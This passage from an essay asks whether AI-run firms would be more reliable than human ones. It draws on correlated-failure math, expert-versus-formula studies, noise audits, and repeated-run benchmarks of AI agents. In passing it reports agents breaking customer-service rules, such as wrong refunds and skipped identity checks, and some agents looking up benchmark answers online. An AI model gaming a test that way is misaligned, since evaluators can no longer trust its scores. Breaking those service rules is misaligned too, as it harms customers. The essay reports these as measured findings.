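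Human firms face a similar choice. Oldroyd, Morris and Dotson (2019), in *Principles or templates?*, analyzed 237 global consulting projects and found that those drawing on general principles were likely to respond better to customers, while those drawing on templates were more cost-effective. An AI-run firm could combine the two by giving ordinary cases to a program and exceptions to a model. Most of its output would then not vary from run to run, although the program will process any exception it fails to detect as an ordinary case.

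An unchanging program repeats its mistakes as consistently as everything else it does. Formal verification can rule out some of these mistakes. It uses a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, and a second program, the proof checker, checks the proof. Such proofs used to take experts years, too long for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

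Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have such a proof than have people review AI-written code. He argues that it does not matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI agent has to try again. On this view, a firm could remove the human reviewer and have more reason to trust its software.

The confidence extends only to what the proof covers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modeled computing environment. Within those limits, they guarantee that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. A refund program with a similar guarantee could still pay every customer the wrong amount. Proving that it pays the right amount would require defining that amount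 precisely, which is hard in the cases that call for judgment.

### Copies that fail together

Errors are correlated when many copies make them on the same cases or on the same days. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 sites, each of which fails on 1% of days. On average, 10 sites fail per day, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the daily number is usually close to 10 and hardly ever exceeds 20. If all the sites share one flaw and fail together, none fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day.

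For n sites that each fail with probability p, where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two sites, the variance of the daily number of failures N is

Var(N) = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ].

| Correlation ρ | Mean failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 |
| 1 (all fail together) | 10 | about 99 |

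With this many sites, a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, even though it would be hard to notice by comparing two sites.

A customer who uses one site sees no difference, because the site fails on 1% of days in every row. Hannan and Freeman's definition of reliability therefore gives different results for a single site and for the whole firm. Correlation between failures matters to the owner, to insurers, and to customers who counted on another site as a backup. An owner who can pay for 50 failures a day is practically safe if the sites fail independently, but has a 97% chance of facing a day with 1,000 failures within a year if they all fail together.

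Intel could tell customers that they did not need a second supplier, because several of its own factories made the same chip. This protected customers against a fire at one factory, but not against a flaw in the process that all the factories shared.

Using different AI models at different sites may help less than hoped. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers.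 These figures concern test questions, and failures in actual operation could be more or less correlated.

Shared flaws are easier to repair, since one correction fixes every copy. Intel gained similarly from keeping its factories alike, because engineers could develop an improvement at one site and easily transfer it to the others. This helps an AI-run firm less if nobody notices the flaw until it has done its damage everywhere.

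### Whether overnight changes remove inertia

Hannan and Freeman define reproducibility as a structure staying the same over time, not as sites matching one another. A firm that can replace the software at all 1,000 sites in one night may avoid inertia, but an owner who rewrites the agents every night has 1,000 identical sites and very little reproducibility in this sense. Customers get the benefit of a stable structure only if the owner mostly leaves it alone.

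An owner could do that for a year and still replace the software within a day when the market shifted, because no members would resist the change. Intel achieved some of this with human employees. Once a central board had approved a change, its factories adopted it together, normally within a week. But engineers complained about having to copy a process when they wanted to improve it, and some resigned.

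For an AI-run firm, the slow part of a change is finding out whether the new version is as reliable as the old one. If a system handles n independent cases without a severe error, we can be about 95% confident that its rate of severe errors is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a firm therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a severe error. Replaying stored cases may take one night, but if the errors appear only with live customers and the firm handles 100 cases a day, the test takes 300 days. A firm whose clients insist on such evidence will change slowly even if nobody inside it objects to change. For fixed programs, a proof can replace some of the trials, so this inertia should be weakest where the work is easiest to specify.

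Copying may also lead to fewer improvements. Feldman and Pentland argue that routines produce change as well as stability. A clerk who handles a complaint in an unusual way may discover a better method. A thousand identical AI agents are likely to try fewer different things than a thousand clerks, unless someone sets up experiments. But once one agent finds a better method, the others can adopt it the same day.

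### The case for copyable firms

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the most ambitious case for this advantage in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines firms staffed entirely by future AI systems that can do nearly anything a human can. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

Patel takes up the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why exceptional corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, who cannot be copied, and that a corporation may not even manage to replicate itself over time. Patel argues that an AI firm could copy its best engineer with all of that engineer's tacit knowledge, or copy a whole team whose members are known to work well together, and could share what any copy learned with all the others. Selection among human firms mostly removes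 the worse ones, while the better ones struggle to reproduce what made them good. If Patel is right, a successful AI firm could multiply almost without loss, and selection would work much faster.

*The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the essay with approval, but some readers were skeptical. A hardware engineer at a company with 300,000 employees could not believe that a computer system would ever replace people in non-trivial jobs. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries, in a field that used to require years of expert effort, are evidence against that view. Another reader objected that a company that replaces its engineers also removes customers from the economy. This might limit how much all such companies could sell, but it would not stop one of them from driving out a competitor staffed by people.

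The field studies suggest a different difficulty, knowing what is worth copying. Patel's examples of teams to replicate include PayPal's founders and SpaceX's early staff, both of which succeeded in particular circumstances. Szulanski warns that a practice may do well for a while through luck, and advises firms to validate it before copying it. An AI firm would have an advantage here because it could run the same team a hundred times and see how often it succeeds, at least when results appear quickly.

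Patel also proposes replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive, with "everything flowing from a single coherent vision". This would end many misunderstandings between departments, but if the chief executive misjudged something, all 30,000 copies would probably misjudge it too. Patel accepts that a very large firm can lose touch with the market and needs profits and losses to correct it. A human company with a bad manager in one division may learn from that division's losses while the others are still earning money. The copied managers may all have made the same mistake before the first losses appear.

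## Comparisons of human judgment with fixed rules

Whether AI is consistent enough for selection to favor it depends partly on how consistent people are at the same work. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared experts with fixed rules, such as a formula that adds up a few facts about each case. Such formulas are far simpler than a language model, but these comparisons are the oldest evidence on replacing human judgment with a procedure.

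### Experts against formulas

One of the earliest comparisons concerned parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to find 21 factors that predicted whether a released prisoner would reoffend. They included age, type of offense and whether the man had ever held a job. Burgess gave each man one point for every favorable factor. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

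Burgess also compared the score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When the score indicated that a man would not violate parole, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it indicated a violation, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%. The score was at least as accurate as either psychiatrist, and it gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists had marked some as uncertain.

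The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He distinguished clinical judgment, in which an expert weighs the facts informally, from mechanical prediction, in which a fixed procedure turns the facts into an answer. In a fair comparison, both methods use the same information and the question has only a few possible answers. The information can include things only a person could observe, such as a nurse's rating of a patient's mood. The statistical method equaled or beat the experts in every study, according to Grove and Meehl's later summary of the book in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

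Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reached much the same conclusion in a 1989 article in *Science*, by which time there were nearly 100 studies. The best-known meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covered 136 studies of human health and behavior. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close to ties. A 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues had similar results. According to Recht, the statistical method did better in 52% of its comparisons, the experts did better in 10%, and the two were about even in 38%.

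Rules usually outperform experts only modestly, and in many fields experts do about as well. Even when the two perform equally well, the rule is attractive to an employer because a formula costs almost nothing to run.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

A rule can outperform an expert even if it is built without data on how past cases turned out. Psychologists call the method bootstrapping, which is different from the statistical method of the same name. An expert judges a few hundred cases, and a researcher finds the weighted sum of the facts in the files that best predicts those judgments. The formula then replaces the expert on new cases. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg built such models of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic, and most of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they were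 based on.

This seems odd, since the model learned everything from the person it outperforms. To see how it can happen, we can split the expert's judgment J into the part that the model reproduces, M, and a remainder, e. If Y is the true outcome and R is the correlation between the expert and the model, then

corr(J, Y) = R × corr(M, Y) + √(1 − R²) × corr(e, Y).

If the remainder is only inconsistency, it doesn't correlate with the outcome, and the last term is zero. With R = 0.8 and a model that correlates 0.5 with the outcome, the expert correlates only 0.4. The model does better because it applies the expert's own policy every time.

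The remainder may also contain insight, such as recognition of a combination of symptoms that a weighted sum cannot represent. In this example, the expert would match the model's accuracy if the remainder correlated about 0.17 with the outcome. Because that correlation is low, the frequent success of such models suggests that experts' departures from their own policies usually contain little useful information.

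In 1974, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan went further and chose the weights at random, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction. On average, these formulas did about as well as the models of experts. This suggests that experts contribute mainly by knowing which facts matter and whether they count for or against. In *Noise* (2016), Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues recommend building business rules by choosing perhaps six to eight relevant variables and weighting them equally.

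### Audits of how much professionals disagree

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his coauthors use the word noise for unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. At one financial firm they worked with, a longtime customer accidentally sent the same application to two offices. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer took the business to a competitor. The customer's decision is a small example of the selection that Hannan and Freeman describe.

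A firm can measure its noise without knowing the right answers. In a noise audit, several professionals independently judge the same realistic cases, and the auditor calculates how far apart their answers are. If one values a case at $600 and another at $1,000, the $400 difference is 50% of their average, so the noise index for this pair is 50%. The auditor then averages the index over all pairs.

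Kahneman and colleagues audited two financial services organizations, with about 70 professionals in one and 50 in the other. Managers had prepared the case files, and the participants did not know that the study was about consistency. Executives had expected judgments to differ by 5% to 10%, but the average difference was 48% in one organization and 60% in the other. Employees with at least five years on the job disagreed about as much as everyone else.

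The later book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), which Kahneman wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gives figures for an insurance company that may partly come from the same audits. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?*, underwriters, who set the price of a policy, differed from one another by a median of 55%, and claims adjusters, who estimate the payout, by 43%. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem* puts the number of underwriters at 48. In remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman said the cases were routine for these specialists, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud.

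People also disagree with themselves. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, and their two estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was 0.61.

A firm with a noise index of 50% is very unreliable by Hannan and Freeman's definition. If the quotes followed a bell curve, an index of 48% would correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 40% of the average quote. But audits may overstate the variation that clients experience, because participants worked alone from a file, while in normal work they might ask a colleague or telephone the customer. The published figures for business also come from only a few organizations.

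### How bias and noise add up

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* includes the formula that connects them to the mean squared error (MSE), a standard measure of total inaccuracy:

MSE = bias² + noise².

Suppose a group of appraisers is right on average but has noise of 20. Its mean squared error is 0 + 400 = 400. A second group guesses too high on average, with a bias of 10, but has noise of only 5. Its mean squared error is 100 + 25 = 125, less than a third as large.

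A rule that is wrong by the same amount every time has no noise. If it overvalues everything by 30, its mean squared error is 900, which is worse than that of either group of appraisers, yet an audit of its consistency would not detect the error. Such an error is easy to correct once somebody finds it. If a bathroom scale always reads four pounds too low, its owner can add four pounds, but no fixed correction works if the reading depends on where the owner stands. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein similarly point out in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* that if a team of shooters all miss in the same direction, we could predict where the next shot will land.

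Squaring also treats errors in both directions as equally harmful, which they may not be in insurance. Customers reject quotes that are too high and accept quotes that are too low, so the firm ends up with the underpriced policies even if its quotes are right on average.

Noise has three components, which are easiest to see among judges who sentence criminals:

- Level noise: some judges are harsher than others on average.
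- Pattern noise: a judge is harsher than usual on certain kinds of case, for example a generally lenient judge who is hard on burglars.
- Occasion noise: the same judge would give a different sentence in the same case on another day.

The squares of level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise add up to the square of total noise. With level noise of 12, pattern noise of 14 and occasion noise of 8, total noise is about 20. Eliminating occasion noise would reduce it only to about 18. Judges can differ widely. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* cites a study in which the average prison sentence was seven years and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

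Suppose that a court picks one of its judges at random to decide every case. All defendants now face the same judge, so level and pattern noise disappear. But that judge's harshness now affects every defendant, and the judge's hostility to burglars affects every burglar. The expected mean squared error stays the same because the court has only converted noise into bias. To reduce the error, the court would have to choose a more accurate judge than average or combine the opinions of several.

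Similarly, a firm that replaces 50 underwriters with copies of one AI model becomes more reliable in Hannan and Freeman's sense, but it becomes more accurate only if the model is better than the average underwriter or varies less from one occasion to the next.

### Facts that the formula does not include

The oldest objection to rules is that each case is unique. Meehl's example was Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A person who knows this will predict that Glotz stays home, while a formula that doesn't account for broken legs will still give a 90% chance of going.

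Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but replied that we can count how often they are right when they claim that a case is different, and should ignore the claim if they do worse than the formula. In 1966, Jack Sawyer reviewed studies that included some in which the expert had information the formula lacked, such as an interview, and still found no advantage for the expert. A broken leg is a persuasive example because it is rare and unmistakable, but most of the reasons people override a rule are common and open to doubt.

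*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call center jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Turnover was a serious problem, with a median stay of 99 days. Once the test was in use, new hires stayed about 25% longer.

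Managers differed in how often they made exceptions, for instance by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with stays that were 6% to 7% shorter. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test missed, those who made more of them should have had better hires. Hoffman and colleagues also found that green and yellow applicants whom managers passed over for a red applicant, then hired in a later month, stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red hires. They found no evidence that managers who made exceptions were getting more productive workers.

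The firms did not randomly assign discretion. The data also did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because every green applicant declined. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's knowledge may be more useful in skilled work or in teams. Their result applies best to simple, repetitive jobs, which are also among the easiest to automate.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

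Comparing judges with formulas is harder when the decision determines which outcomes we see. If a judge at a bail hearing releases a defendant before trial, we learn whether he comes back to court and stays out of trouble. If the judge keeps him in jail, we can't tell whether a formula that would have released him was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces it to data that come from the same decision system researchers hope to improve.

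Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using bail records from New York City. Some judges there release more defendants than others, although they see similar cases. The researchers therefore started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behavior after release they knew, and had an algorithm choose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. A model that predicted the judges' own decisions also outperformed the judges, as in Goldberg's study.

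*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city did worse than an algorithm, even though they could see its risk scores. The judges often overrode the algorithm, and the study compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%, and nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

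The other 10% did better than the algorithm. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the algorithm did not consider, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. So some experts do have useful private knowledge, but a court would have struggled to identify these judges in advance, since their age, politics and years of experience were similar to their colleagues'. They were, however, much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

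*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports contrary evidence from a trial of 1,891 hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw a formula's recommendation. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. A language model from 2024 or earlier also did worse when used in place of the judge.

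The bail studies conflict less than they appear to because they tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County analysis also tested the threshold at which the formula recommended cash bail. The formula recommended it much more often than the judge imposed it, including for many people who would have caused no trouble. A rule can rank people well and still be consistently too harsh, which makes it biased but not noisy.

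Ordinary people have sometimes matched a formula too. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which 400 online participants read short descriptions of defendants and predicted reoffending with 62% accuracy. COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool, was 65% accurate. A replication had nearly identical results under the same conditions, but algorithms did better on three other datasets. Their advantage was largest when participants got no immediate feedback on whether each guess was right, and judges rarely get such feedback.

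### Whether the contest is fair

Recht argues that the comparisons favor rules almost by definition, because they score predictions by averages, and averages are the best predictions under that scoring. Suppose that 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them recover. A forecaster who has only the record and is scored by average squared error does best by predicting 70% for every patient, which scores 0.21. A doctor who predicts 50% for half of them and 90% for the other half, with no insight into who will recover, scores 0.25. The extra 0.04 is the square of 0.2, which is how far each of the doctor's predictions is from 0.7.

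This is a good reason not to conclude that formulas are better at everything doctors do. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. But this objection matters less for organizational selection than for an individual patient, because insurers, investors and large customers also judge an organization by its average results over many cases.

Another criticism is that organizations benefit from differences of opinion. Kahneman replies in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* that noise means only "the variability where you don't want it", as when two underwriters price the same risk differently. This answers the criticism by definition and leaves each firm to decide which variation it wants. An insurer whose underwriters all charge the same price for the same risk will not find out whether a lower price would have brought in more good customers.

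Rules also become outdated. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, whereas medical risk assessments may go unchanged for decades even though they lose accuracy within years. A firm that keeps following an old formula remains consistent and is inert in Hannan and Freeman's sense.

Fixed rules did well in these studies largely because they give the same output for the same input. The formula was also known, at least to its owner, so anyone with access to it could find and correct a bias, or tell a prisoner which of Burgess's 21 points he had missed. A language model may answer differently when given the same file twice, and nobody can write down the rule that produced its answer.

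## Experiments that run the same AI task many times

Most tests of AI systems give each task once and report the share that the system gets right. A single run cannot show whether the system would succeed again, so some researchers repeat each task under the same conditions and compare the results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's AI agent that approves the same refund request on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two. An airline that treated real customers this way could lose their trust and perhaps face lawsuits.

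### Two measures of consistency

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p each time it attempts a certain task. If the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds on all of k attempts is

pass^k = p^k.

Rabanser and colleagues also use outcome consistency, which is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)².

It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time.

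| Success rate on each attempt | Outcome consistency | Succeeds 8 times in a row | Succeeds 100 times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | almost never | almost never |
| 50% | 0 | 0.4% | almost never |
| 90% | 0.64 | 43% | almost never |
| 99% | 0.96 | 92% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 99% | 90% |

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (its pass^8). Its outcome consistency is 0.64, the same as that of an agent that fails on 90% of attempts. Outcome consistency therefore shares a weakness with Hannan and Freeman's definition of reliability, which also counts uniformly poor work as reliable. Pass^k does not have this weakness, because an agent can score high on it only by succeeding.

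Two agents with the same average accuracy can also differ in consistency. Suppose one agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both are 90% accurate, but the second has an outcome consistency of 1 and succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks. Its owner can identify the tasks it fails and give them to someone else. The first agent's owner cannot do this, because any attempt at any task might fail.

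### How the Princeton study tested 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used two sets of tasks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and people typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the agent succeeds only if it leaves the booking database in exactly the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used the remaining 26.

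The study divides reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is more confident about the tasks it gets right.
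- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how little harm results when it does.

Consistent outcomes across runs are closest to what Hannan and Freeman meant by reliability. Whether the AI takes similar steps each time matters mainly to an auditor who has to reconstruct a decision.

Each agent attempted every task five times. To test robustness, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, renamed and rearranged data fields, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o model write five paraphrases of each task with the abbreviations and typing errors of ordinary users. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records for broken rules.

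Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability to get the overall score. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. For example, an agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. The final scores, in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, range from 17% to 80% for accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 for overall reliability. This contrast is partly due to the scales. Even the weakest model scored 0.92 for robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, so that third had little room to rise. Reliability still lags, but by less, when progress is measured by distance from a perfect score. The top-ranked agent's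 shortfall is 58% smaller than the weakest model's in reliability and 70% smaller in accuracy.

Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show how the airline results changed across three models.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21% | 60% | 80% |
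| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration (confidence matches success rate) | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination (more confident when right) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Outcome consistency improved least. GPT-5.5's score of 0.83 means that on roughly five to seven of the 26 airline tasks, at least one of the five runs ended differently from the others. Its score on GAIA was only 0.60, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, which implies that runs disagreed on about 40% to 60% of the tasks. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model more than two years older, scored 0.84 on GAIA and tied with the best models, but mostly because it failed the same questions in every run. It got only 13% of the questions right.

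Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. The pattern may also arise partly because a model that finds nearly every task too hard will fail every time, which counts as consistent. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and on GAIA the cost of the same task varied widely between runs.

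With only five runs per task, the consistency scores are slightly too high. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0. In an earlier version of the study, the scores were too low. The researchers' blog post *New Paper* gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, but a mistake in the formula had set every task to zero unless all five runs agreed, so those figures were in effect the share of tasks with unanimous results.

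Calibration improved much more. GPT-5.5's score of 0.89 means that its stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 67 points for Claude 3 Haiku. But a firm can't always use a well-calibrated agent's confidence to decide which cases to pass to a person. An agent that is 80% confident about every case and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but it is as confident about its failures as about its successes. Discrimination is the probability that an agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Discrimination has generally risen on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it has hardly improved, and some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

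Agents handled failing tools and rearranged data well, but rewording the tasks made some of them much less accurate. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% of its accuracy on paraphrased tasks, so its success rate would have fallen from 68.5% to about 53%. Other agents lost no accuracy. Most leading models handled paraphrases well on the airline tasks, perhaps because a booking allows only a few valid actions. On an open question, an agent that slightly misreads the wording may spend the whole task searching for the wrong thing.

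Newer agents broke far fewer rules than older ones. Claude 3 Haiku violated at least one rule on 64% of the airline tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on 6%. The remaining violations were only slightly less severe. On a scale where a medium violation counts 0.5 and a severe one counts 1, the average was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.60 for GPT-5.5, though the GPT-5.5 average is based on very few cases. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models.

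### Whether better models make the question go away

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, which is a reason to measure reliability separately from accuracy. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, because an agent that gets everything right is perfectly consistent and can be fully confident every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

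The study's own data give the objection some support, because the four most accurate agents also had the four highest scores for outcome consistency. A firm that uses AI for one fixed kind of work may not make that work harder each year, so its agent could get close enough to perfect that run-to-run variation stops mattering. How close it needs to get depends on the volume of work and how much harm a mistake would do. An agent with a success rate of 99.9% still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, which may be trivial for restaurant bookings but unacceptable for payments. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but not an acceptable replacement for that person.

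The study has several limitations. It used only two sets of tasks, a narrow sample of what agents do. Each model ran in only one scaffold, the software that connects it to its tools, and a different scaffold might have made it more or less consistent. A language model judged the safety violations. The researchers minimized randomness where they could, so agents in ordinary use may vary more. They also had to repair GAIA after finding that some agents could look up the answers, for instance on websites that host the test. Stronger models have appeared since May 2026, so the scores may understate what agents can do now.

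No people took the test repeatedly, which is the most important gap for the question of selection. People do well on GAIA, but we don't know whether the same person would answer the same question correctly five times. The results show that AI agents are inconsistent, but not that they are less consistent than the employees they might replace.

### Why a model varies when chance is switched off

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the answer to a given question the same every time, but in practice the answer often varies.

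Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation between runs to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

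The order in which a model adds numbers depends on how many requests the server is processing together, and so on how many other people are using it at the time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the resulting tiny difference in rounding can change which one is more probable. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token, so two answers to the same prompt may differ more as they go on.

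Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference was harmless, but an agent choosing between two actions may vary in the same way and issue a refund on one run but refuse it on another.

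To remove the variation, the company rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests arrive together. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix made the software slower, though the company had put little effort into making it fast. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix, about 60% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

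Changing the hardware can bring the differences back. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors affect a model's answers even at temperature zero. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, because a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning. A firm that runs its own model can hold all these conditions constant, but one that rents a model usually depends on the provider to do so.

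Run-to-run variation in the strict sense is therefore more an engineering choice than an unavoidable property of AI. If clients cared enough about getting identical answers to identical questions, an AI-run firm could provide them by paying for somewhat slower computing. No comparable fix exists for a human underwriter who values the same case differently on Monday and Thursday.

### Identical answers and small changes in wording

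With this fix, an agent that miscalculates a refund will make the same mistake every time, so rerunning the task will not reveal it. If independent runs disagree, the agent's owner at least has a warning that the case is difficult.

Customers also rarely send exactly the same text. Two people with the same delayed flight will describe it differently but expect the same compensation. A model that gives identical answers to identical requests can still treat them differently, so sensitivity to wording matters more to most clients than variation on exact repeats.

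*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typing errors and informal wording to text that models had to judge by choosing one of two options or neither. It ran its locally hosted models at temperature zero to separate the effect of these changes from random variation between runs. With a moderate amount of informal wording, a Llama model changed about 12% of its decisions, while a GPT model changed about 2% when each type of disturbance was applied alone. Larger and newer models were generally more stable, and every model changed the most decisions when several disturbances were combined.

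Legal language may be harder for models. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) examined whether models can predict how an ordinary English speaker would understand a legal text, a use that some scholars and federal judges had tried. Subtle differences in the prompt changed the models' answers, and even the best models only weakly predicted what native speakers thought.

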